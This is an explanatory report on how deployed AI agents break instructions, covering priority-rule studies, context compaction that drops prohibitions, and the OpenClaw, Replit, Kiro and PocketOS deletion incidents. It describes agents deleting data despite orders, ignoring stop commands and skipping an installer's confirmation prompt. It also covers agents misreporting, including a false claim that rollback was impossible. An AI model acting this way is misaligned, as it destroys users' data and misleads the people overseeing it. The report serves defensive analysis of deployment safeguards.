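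Three open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) ran each scenario three times under each of three arrangements, for a total of 1,383 completed runs. In the basic arrangement, the models followed the procedure in 28 to 97 percent of conflicts, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. Both extremes occurred in permission conflicts, where GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI, usually declined to take the forbidden action and Llama-3.3-70B, from Meta, almost always took it. A deployer that replaced one model with the other could therefore reverse its agent's behavior without changing the instructions.

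The models stopped to ask in 5.9 percent of runs, named the conflict or justified their choice in another 5.1 percent, and disclosed nothing in the remaining 89 percent. The true rate of silence may be somewhat lower, because Pandey used a word search that would miss unusual phrasing. More seriously, Pandey seems to have scored only the model's first reply. When that reply was a tool call, it came with no text 98.8 percent of the time. Some models might have explained themselves after the tool had run, though that would have been too late if the tool had deleted an account.

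### When a priority rule overrides a prohibition

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which source to follow. Pandey added a sentence at the top of the prompt saying that the procedures "MUST take absolute and total precedence" over memory in any conflict. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which the agent followed the procedure before and after this change. Pandey left out runs in which the agent followed neither source or both.

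| Kind of conflict | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 52 → 41 | 81 → 87 | 88 → 100 |
| Format | 39 → 65 | 32 → 83 | 87 → 97 |
| Steps | 48 → 36 | 84 → 92 | 94 → 100 |
| Permissions | 77 → 92 | 97 → 97 | 28 → 90 |

The sentence mostly worked on the two stronger models, although Llama-3.3-70B still broke it in 17 percent of format conflicts. On the smallest model it failed to secure compliance in conflicts over facts and steps. (The declines there are small enough to be chance.)

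GPT-OSS-20B's jump from 28 to 90 percent on permissions should worry deployers most. The model had usually refused to carry out irreversible actions that the user's saved note forbade, such as deleting accounts, but with the sentence added it nearly always carried them out. The sentence didn't mention safety or permissions, and a deployer might well add it just to stop agents from using an outdated server address. The model also stopped to ask in only 7 percent of its runs with the sentence, compared with about 20 percent without it.

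In one sense the model acted correctly, because the deployer had told it that procedures always take priority. The deployer's mistake was to write one rule for every kind of conflict. Pandey suggests that when one source forbids an irreversible action and the other requires it, the prohibition is the safer default, since people can usually take a postponed action later. A deployer could therefore specify that procedures outrank memory, except that a prohibition on deleting, sending or paying stands until a person lifts it.

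The exception will not suit every case. An employee's old note should not block an urgent security fix forever, and waiting can also be irreversible, as the case of the Red patient shows. The deployer still has to decide, for each consequential action, whether acting wrongly or waiting would do more harm.

Pandey wrote and reviewed all the scenarios alone, and real notes and procedures rarely contradict each other so clearly. The three models are also much weaker than the best commercial ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current commercial agent will behave. But the danger in a blanket priority rule comes from its content, and a model that is better at following instructions might apply it even more consistently.

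### Position, role and label

When a model ignores a deployer's policy, the cause is hard to identify. The policy usually comes first in the text, arrives in a system message (the channel reserved for standing instructions), and has a heading that identifies it as policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated the effects of position, role and label by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. The study used 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as two different styles for naming the fields in a file. It tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 26 setups and almost 1.9 million scored replies.

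When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the setup, compared with only 23 to 63 percent when the lines were in separate messages. So the models chose largely by order, which usually has nothing to do with what the deployer wants. This contradicts the suggestion by Kotha and colleagues that models other than GPT-5 choose at random.

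The system message gave less protection than the official rankings imply. When a deployer's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model (from the Chinese company Alibaba) followed the later instructions in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most conflicts in which they acted. But in tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, all 26 setups followed the policy less often when it was a real system message than when the same text came first as a labeled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

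Explicit priority numbers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning helped the Qwen models follow them, but no model followed even two levels of priority in 95 percent of its replies. Commercial models may do better with few levels but still do poorly with many. Pandey cites a separate benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 39.5 percent with up to 12 levels, although it scored above 99 percent on ordinary two-level tests.

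Laddha and colleagues also found that models almost never mention a conflict. At most 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. They too only searched for keywords, but they used far more scenarios and mostly different models, which makes Pandey's similar finding more credible.

The two studies found different effects of order. Pandey found that in conflicts over facts and steps, models followed a procedure more often when it was closer to the user's request, and therefore later in the prompt. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually followed the earlier of two conflicting lines in the same message. The models, the length of the instructions and the layout all differed, so both results can be right. A deployer should test its own prompt in both orders rather than adopt "put the important rule first" or "put it last"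 as a general policy.

The scheduling prompt shows what can go wrong if nobody tests. The consent rule comes before the rule about assigning slots, so a model that favors earlier rules would tend to protect consent. But the lookup rule also comes before the rule about calling 911, so the same model would tend to check the patient's record while someone with an emergency waits.

### "Be resourceful" and "stand down"

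Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe conflicting instructions that caused damage. A research lab at the University of Cincinnati used six AI agents in its daily work. The main one used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run commands on the lab's computer without anyone checking them first. Its standing instructions were to "ask first" about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". The instructions included no policy on installing software.

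The head of the lab asked the agents about a new tool for software developers, and the main agent recommended installing it immediately. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it. The head of the lab agreed to wait. The second agent then messaged the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

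Six hours after that exchange, the head of the lab forwarded, for discussion only, a social media thread about the same tool and asked for the day's insights. The main agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head of the lab replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began at once.

The installer stopped to ask for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the question. This installed 107 unauthorized components and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package for the whole computer and tried to install another with administrator rights, but the operating system blocked that attempt. About twelve minutes after the conversation began, the head of the lab noticed and told the agent to stop. The second agent found and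 removed the computer-wide package the next day, but the rest of the damage was discovered only in a fuller review days later.

The agent was open about the installation but did not disclose the conflict. The message that Cuadros and Maiga quote omits the order to stand down, and the agent left no time for an answer. Its first account of the incident was also misleading, because it described the refusal of administrator rights as a missing component that had caused the process to fail.

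### Whether prohibitions belong in software

Cuadros and Maiga conclude that software must enforce prohibitions, because new content or a competing instruction can outweigh any message. The incident offers some direct support for this. The agent acknowledged the order to stand down and later acted against it, while the refusal of administrator rights remained effective. The installer's request for confirmation also came from software, but the agent could answer it by itself. Such a safeguard therefore works only if the agent cannot change it or switch it off.

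When given a priority rule, the more obedient models in Pandey's study followed it in roughly 83 to 100 percent of conflicts. An agent that faced 200 conflicts a year and followed the rule in 97 percent of them would break it six times. Six formatting errors in reports would hardly matter, but wrongly deleting six customer accounts would be a serious failure.

However, one incident cannot show that messages never suffice, and the lab had not tried a strong one. The agent received the lab's order as a note from another agent, and its standing instructions did not give prohibitions priority over resourcefulness. A line in those instructions that named the tool might have worked, as the specific sentence about the bonus did for So and Imas. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the forwarded thread from the effects of the lab's loose permissions, the agent's earlier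 enthusiasm for the tool, or a general weakness in following instructions. Cuadros also built and operated the system, although the timeline is based mainly on logs.

Enforcement also has drawbacks. An agent with free use of the command line could fetch a banned tool in several ways, so the lab would have to restrict installations in general, which would slow down an agent whose job included maintaining the lab's systems. Many prohibitions are impossible to program. Software can refuse a booking when the consent field is empty, but it cannot reliably detect whether an assistant is pressuring a patient to consent.

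The conclusion is therefore right for a small class of prohibitions, those on actions that software can recognize and that would do serious or lasting harm. This lab should have enforced such a prohibition. It knew that the agent wanted to install the tool, because the agent had said so six hours earlier. Requiring a person's approval for each installation would have taken the head of the lab a few moments each time, and only the lab could have changed the agent's permissions.

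### What a deployer can reasonably do

A deployer should start by collecting every text that can instruct the agent, including the system prompt, procedures, saved memory and tool descriptions. Someone who reads only the system prompt will miss a conflict between a procedure and a saved note. Comparing every rule with every other soon becomes impractical, since 40 rules make 780 pairs. It is quicker to list the agent's consequential actions, such as booking, paying, sending and deleting, and gather the rules that apply to each. A model can do a first pass, and OpenAI offers a prompt optimizer for this purpose. Because memory keeps changing, Pandey also proposes an automatic check that compares saved notes with procedures before the agent receives either, and refers any conflict to the user.

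The deployer should then test each conflict it has found by writing a case in which both rules apply and recording which one the agent follows and whether it mentions the other. A few runs are not enough because a model's output varies from one run to the next, as OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* notes. If an agent makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, three runs will show no error 73 percent of the time, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of seeing the error. Running a text-only test that many times costs very little. The deployer should run the tests with the rules in both orders, and repeat them whenever it changes the model or adds a priority rule.

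Agents should also have to report conflicts. An instruction to mention them may not be enough when the agent replies with only a tool call and no message, but the deployer can build the report into the tool. For example, the clinic's booking tool could have a required field for any rule that the booking would break, and send the request to a nurse whenever the agent lists one. Neither Pandey nor Laddha and colleagues tested such a field, and an agent might leave it blank or write "none" by default, so the clinic should include it in its collision tests.

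Finally, the deployer should enforce its few absolute prohibitions in software. The clinic's booking system can reject any booking without recorded consent, whatever the agent decides. The clinic must then give urgent patients another route, such as the held slot and the duty nurse, or the block will leave them without care. Rules that require an action are harder to enforce, because software cannot easily tell when the agent should have told someone to call 911. The clinic can reduce its dependence on the agent by showing every patient that advice before the conversation starts.

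A small clinic can carry out these measures, and now that OpenAI has published the warning, a deployer has little excuse for skipping them when its agent can delete data or make payments. The measures will still miss some conflicts. Two rules can look consistent until an unforeseen situation arises. A review is also more likely to catch "always" against "never" than "ask first" against "be resourceful", where the conflict depends on how uncertain the agent judges a situation to be. The scenarios in Pandey's study each set two sources against each other, while a real agent may face conflicts among several at once. Reviewing the written rules also cannot protect a rule that is lost while the agent is working, for example when compaction leaves it out of the summary.

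## Long tasks: the inbox deletion of February 2026

An agent can lose a clear rule partway through a long task. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, reported that this had happened to an agent working on her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source harness that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini.

According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting mail.

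Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete messages in bulk. It labeled one command a "Nuclear option" for everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of mail to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes.

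The screenshot is good evidence that the agent ran these commands and that the messages did not stop it, although it covers only a few minutes and Yue chose what to post. The amount of mail she lost is less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says she lost hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

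Yue's own explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, but other things may have contributed. Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. VelvetShark, a maintainer of the software, writes in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* that developers fixed several compaction bugs in late February. Losing the original instruction also cannot explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The agent later apologized for breaking the rule, but this is little evidence of what happened, because Yue had reminded it of the rule when she asked what went wrong.

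### How a summary drops a rule

Every email an agent reads adds to the text that the harness sends the model at each step. When that text approaches the limit of the context window, OpenClaw compacts it in four steps, as VelvetShark describes:

1. The harness prompts the model to save anything important to files.
2. A model summarizes the older part of the session.
3. The harness replaces that part with the summary, but keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and reloads certain files from disk.
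4. The agent continues from this shorter text.

If one large tool result pushes the text past the limit, OpenClaw skips the first step and compresses everything at once. According to VelvetShark, the default safety margin of 20,000 tokens is often too small to prevent this. The full transcript stays on disk, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model.

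In this invented example, an agent checks a company's folder of 1,400 invoices for duplicates.

| Point in the session | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Start | The request: "List the invoices that look like duplicates. Don't delete any until I approve." |
| After 40 invoices | The request, the 40 invoices and a list of three likely duplicates |
| After 900 invoices | The request, 900 invoices and a list of 71 likely duplicates, which nearly fill the context window |
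| After compaction | "Task: clear duplicate invoices. Checked 900 of 1,400. Found 71 duplicates, listed below. Next: continue from invoice 901." |

The summary changes "list" to "clear" and omits the approval requirement, though its numbers are correct and it contains enough for the agent to continue. If the agent then deletes 71 invoices, it is following the only version of the task it has.

### How often compaction loses rules

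*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the incident with a test inbox of 460 emails and an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The user asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. After the harness compacted the session at 100,000 tokens, the user said something like "keep going" without approving any deletion.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. The researchers then repeated the sessions with the rule restated right after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13. In one of these, it asked for confirmation and deleted an email in the same step. Losing the rule explains much of the problem but not all. The 30 percent figure is rough because the 100 sessions came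 from only 20 summaries, each continued in five ways.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. Chen gave seven models rules such as "never email anyone outside the company" and later asked them to do what the rules forbade. With the full history, no model complied. After compaction, they complied 30 percent of the time. Chen then edited the compaction summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

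Chen deliberately made the summaries short, which probably raised the violation rate. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Compaction also increased violations of a company's own policies far more than violations of rules that models follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. A deployer's own rules are most at risk because the model has no other source for them.

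Stronger models also leave rules out of their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

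Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Compaction dropped 6 percent of users' instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions, even though it needs them to do the task correctly. An agent can also work out much of what it is building from the files it has already written, but it can't tell from the files which ones it was told not to touch.

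A deployer may not notice when compaction drops a rule. Among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows had almost the same task scores when they compacted earlier and more often. However, Salle and colleagues did not show that lost rules led to cheating, since the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

### Drift while the rule is still there

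Agents can also break a rule that is still in the context window, much as a chatbot's safeguards can weaken in a long conversation. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models eight formatting rules and had them debug a simulated website. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent of the time at turn 16, when it still included a required incident number in every answer.

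A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have thought the rules were working. But the effect isn't universal, since Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. A model might also follow a ban on deleting data more reliably than a ban on bullet points. Gamage found that failures increased with the amount of text, and that the number of turns made little difference after accounting for this. A deployer that limits session length should therefore set the limit in tokens rather than turns.

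An agent may also drift from its assigned goal. In *Technical Report* (2025), all the agents tested did so to some degree over long runs with competing goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reran a stock-trading simulation from that work with newer models. Their goal was to maximize profit, but messages urged them to cut emissions instead. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps.

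The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and across the stock-trading tests only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. So a company that starts a long task with a cheap model and finishes it with a better one cannot assume the better model will correct the earlier drift.

Deployers can make an agent more likely to break rules by urging it to finish. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents three computer-operations tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Prompting the agents to persist raised the rate of violations in every model. With that prompting, agents broke the rule in 65.3 percent of runs when the user left everything to them and 41.7 percent when the user asked questions. Questions removed the increase caused by the prompting, but many violations remained.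 Users also tend to supervise less as they gain experience. According to Anthropic figures cited in the study, new users approve every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent.

### The arithmetic of task length

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That figure is the person's working time, not the agent's running time.

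Many deployers need better than even odds of success. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour, the chance of finishing a task of *t* hours would be 0.5^(t/27). A task could then last about 4.1 hours (27 × ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.5) for a 90 percent chance of success, or about 23 minutes for a 99 percent chance.

The assumption of a constant failure rate is a simplification. In the re-created inbox incident, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 percent of sessions afterward, so the risk of breaking the user's rule jumped at one point instead of building up evenly. METR's figure also comes largely from software tasks and measures whether the model completed them. Because an agent can complete a task while breaking the user's restrictions, 4.1 hours is a rough guide to success but of little use for predicting whether the agent will follow those restrictions.

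Errors also compound over the steps of a long task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, said that a system with 95 percent accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). If any error ruins the result, the system succeeds only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

Checkpoints improve these odds only if someone can catch and fix a failure. Suppose a deployer divides a 27-hour task into nine parts of three hours. Each part succeeds 92.6 percent of the time, but all nine still succeed together only half the time. Now suppose a reviewer checks each part and the agent gets one more try at any part that the reviewer rejects:

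| Share of failed parts that the reviewer catches | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 69% |
| All | 95% |

These figures hold only if the second try is independent of the first. If a known weakness caused the failure and the trigger is still present, the agent will probably fail again. A second try is also useless once the agent has deleted the only copy of something, so the check has to come before any irreversible action.

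### Keeping rules outside the conversation

The most direct way to protect restrictions from compaction is to store them outside the text being summarized. Chen delivered the same policies in different ways and then compacted the session. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy was an instruction from the user, but did not rise when it was in the system message, which the harness preserved.

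Wang and colleagues automated this for rules that users give in conversation. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting restriction to a separate list, which the harness adds after every summary. Ordinary summaries kept 17 percent of restrictions on average, while the list kept more than 90 percent. The method took at most 13 seconds of processing per 100,000 tokens and required no change to the main model. Emphasizing the rules helped much less. In one setup, introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised the share of rules kept from 24 to 38 percent.

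OpenClaw users can do something similar by hand. VelvetShark advises putting lasting rules in files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, which the harness reloads from disk. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's description of the software, the harness shows the model AGENTS.md at every turn, but the agent reads MEMORY.md only when it starts. If that is right, AGENTS.md is the safer place, because a later compaction could remove a rule stored in MEMORY.md from the model's context. Yue's agent wrote its new rule about getting approval in MEMORY.md.

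A rule can remain in the text and still have little effect. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), an account of months-long software projects, has the agent reread its rule files at each new stage, on the theory that models skim text that is always there. The 13 sessions with a restated rule show that even a rule the agent has just read may fail. VelvetShark concludes that "Prompts aren't enforcement", so an agent that must not delete anything should not have permission to delete.

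### Fresh sessions and written handoffs

A deployer can avoid compaction by dividing the work into sessions too short to need it. Wang and colleagues' 460 emails came to about 157,000 tokens, so at that rate fewer than 600 emails would fill a 200,000-token context window. A batch of 100 would use about 34,000 tokens. Yue could have started a new session for each batch, with the same instruction not to act.

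Each session should end with a written handoff so the next one knows where to start. *Memory as Infrastructure* quotes Anthropic's advice to keep such records between sessions because "compaction isn't sufficient". The paper's own method includes a log that the agent adds to at every decision and never rewrites, so later summaries cannot alter earlier entries. The handoff should repeat the user's restrictions word for word, then list what is done and what comes next. It should leave out the old transcript, since Menon and colleagues found that models may continue the drift they see in a transcript.

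Splitting the work into batches takes some setup time, and the agent may miss connections between batches, such as two copies of a newsletter in different ones. That is a minor loss for an inbox. Tasks that require the agent to compare everything at once, such as finding a contradiction in 2,000 pages of contracts, are harder to divide, so the deployer has to rely more on stored rules and limited permissions.

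### Tests at full scale and a stop that works

Yue's weeks of testing on a small inbox gave her little evidence about her real one, because the amount of mail triggered compaction and the small inbox may never have held enough. Running the same test for longer would not have helped. A deployer should test on a copy of the full data, or set the compaction threshold low enough that a small test triggers compaction several times. In either case, the deployer should then ask the agent to do something the rule forbids.

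OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were also worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed, the company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and restored limited access after testing the changes. A small deployer can follow the same steps with one agent and one task.

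Deployers should test the stop control. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw already recognized a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She had not sent that word by itself. In version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. Yue had typed both phrases, though the release notes do not mention her.

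A longer list of phrases is an improvement, but the software still required the phrase to stand alone, so a hurried message like "Stop don't do anything" would probably still fail. A button that halts the agent's processes from any device would be better, because it doesn't depend on the user's wording or on the model following instructions. The deployer should test the button once during a real run before leaving the agent unattended.

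### What Yue owed

Yue was both the deployer and the user, because she decided the agent's task, instructions and access. On the known facts, she probably breached no duty to anyone else. Tom's Hardware describes the account as personal, and the known loss was hers. Negligence law concerns harm to other people, and the EU's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", which seems fair, but people are generally free to risk their own property.

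But some messages in a personal inbox also matter to other people. If a landlord's AI agent deletes a tenant's report of a gas leak, the tenant may be hurt. An employee who connects a work account puts the employer's records at risk, and an agent that can send email can harm anyone in the address book. A private person who deploys an agent therefore owes more care the more the agent can affect others.

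If Yue's agent had harmed someone else this way, she would have had a weak defense. OpenClaw (2026) had already documented that compaction was on by default and replaced older conversation with a summary. Adding her restriction to AGENTS.md would have taken about a minute, and nobody else could have known that this inbox mattered more than the test inbox.

### What OpenClaw's makers owed

The makers of OpenClaw had a duty to their users. Ahmed (2026) points out in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the first sentence on their website began "Clears your inbox". Working through a full inbox was therefore an advertised use, and a full inbox is long enough to trigger compaction. The makers could also have foreseen that users would state restrictions in the chat, since they give the agent its tasks there. The makers knew that compaction could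 lose important information, since they had built a step to save notes before it.

In their defense, OpenClaw's makers cannot test every use of an open-source project, and they had documented how compaction works. Chen and Wang and colleagues published their measurements only after the incident, so the makers may not have known how often a summary would drop a user's restriction. They could have found out by running the agent on a few large inboxes, which is reasonable to expect of makers who promise that their software can clear them. Documentation is also a weak safeguard here, like a manual's warning about an unguarded blade.

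The stop control is harder to defend. Anyone who builds an agent that deletes things should expect a user to panic and type something other than the exact stop command. Making the agent recognize more phrases was evidently quick. The makers should have provided an obvious way to halt the agent before they advertised it for people's real email.

Harness makers can now also reasonably be expected to keep users' restrictions separate from the summary. Chen's version of this added about 47 tokens to the context and brought violations back to zero in the main test. Since Yue's posts and the experiments that followed, a harness maker can no longer plausibly claim not to know that summaries drop prohibitions. A maker that still relies on the summary to preserve them should at least tell the user, when compaction happens, which restrictions the agent still has.

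## Coding agents that deleted production data

An agent cannot delete data that it has no permission to delete, even if it fails to follow its instructions. Three coding agents had far more access than their tasks required, and each destroyed, or reportedly destroyed, part of a production system (the live software and data that a business's customers rely on). The incidents happened at Replit in July 2025, Amazon in December 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026, so Amazon and PocketOS had a chance to learn from earlier incidents.

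### Replit, July 2025

Replit hosts software and sells an AI agent that builds software from a customer's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using the agent to build an app. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and about as many company profiles, according to SaaStr.

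Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, so it was only an instruction. The agent could also reach the live data directly, because Replit used a single database for testing and the published app.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and within days announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database by default.

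Software teams kept test data apart from live data long before AI agents existed, so Replit could see the danger without knowing anything about agents. Its customers had been asking on its forum since at least January 2025 how to run separate databases. Someone replied in *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?* that separation would be ideal but that Replit did not directly allow it. Customers could set up a second database with another company instead, in one case for free. But SaaStr never imagined that its test and live versions shared a database. Replit was selling to people who do not normally ask about such things, and it could have fixed the problem once for all of them.

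### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in a region in mainland China. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

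Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that could have caused the same trouble with any tool or by hand. It said that no customer had asked about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

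Outsiders cannot check much of this. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

Even by Amazon's account, Amazon was at fault, because it employed the engineer, configured the role and built the agent. Calling the incident "user error" only moves the blame from one part of the company to another. The comparison with other tools is partly right, since too much access makes any tool dangerous, but an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that command, while an agent can issue it without being told to.

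Amazon afterward made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which takes only some of a second engineer's time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of agent failures, that a rule requiring two people's approval already existed and that Kiro bypassed it by using the engineer's access. If so, Amazon had the right rule but had not applied it to the agent. According to Engadget, Amazon had also set a goal that 80 percent of its employees use Kiro every week. An employer that presses its staff to use an agent has more reason to check the agent's access first.

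### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for their bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a commercial product, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of a hosting company called Railway. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. It describes four links in a chain:

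1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It came across a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway.
2. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that authorizes requests. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
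3. The agent sent Railway one deletion request, and Railway's software carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data.
4. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy that PocketOS could still find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By Monday, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

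In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms the deletion but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token could do everything. He says that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had a token for its entire account, though he concedes that Railway's design steered customers toward account-wide tokens. He describes the narrower tokens as limiting which project or environment a customer's software can reach, but does not mention limits on what it can do there. A narrower token for managing production domains might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

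The second disagreement is about backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything, so those copies did not help the rental firms on Saturday.

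### Who could have broken each link

Four companies could have interrupted the chain of events: PocketOS, the customer and deployer; Cursor, which made the agent; Railway, the host; and Anthropic, which developed the model.

| Link | Cheapest remedy | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to fix a credential problem by deleting storage | Make the agent stop and report credential problems | Cursor, or Anthropic through training |
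| The agent finds a token | Keep tokens out of files the agent can read | PocketOS |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | Delay deletion so that the customer can cancel it | Railway |
| The backups go too | Keep a copy with another company | PocketOS |

The first link is the hardest to break reliably. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to a hosting company. Cursor could have written a broader rule with little effort, but the agent might have broken that too. Anthropic could also train the model to stop in such situations, but retraining takes time and may not work.

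PocketOS could have moved the token in a few minutes. Crane says the company would never have stored it in that file had anyone known it could delete volumes. This is a fair excuse for underestimating the danger, though PocketOS would not have had it if Railway had labeled the token clearly. Still, a token is a credential whatever it can do, and leaving one where an agent can read it makes the agent more likely to use it.

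Railway had the cheapest remedy. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. It now pays for two extra days of storage for each volume deleted this way, and the delay protects all customers against mistaken deletions by any agent or engineer.

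PocketOS could have copied its database to another company's servers each night, which is usually a minor expense for a small business. It had reason to do so, because Railway had warned of the risk in its documentation. Railway could also have protected all its customers' backups by delaying their deletion, as it now does.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says little about PocketOS. But PocketOS chose those suppliers, and it was responsible to the rental firms that bought its service for that choice and for protecting their records. How a court would divide the liability is a separate matter.

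### When the danger became known

After July 2025, anyone who followed technology news could have known that a coding agent might destroy live data despite repeated orders not to. Amazon, which sells such an agent, almost certainly knew this by December.

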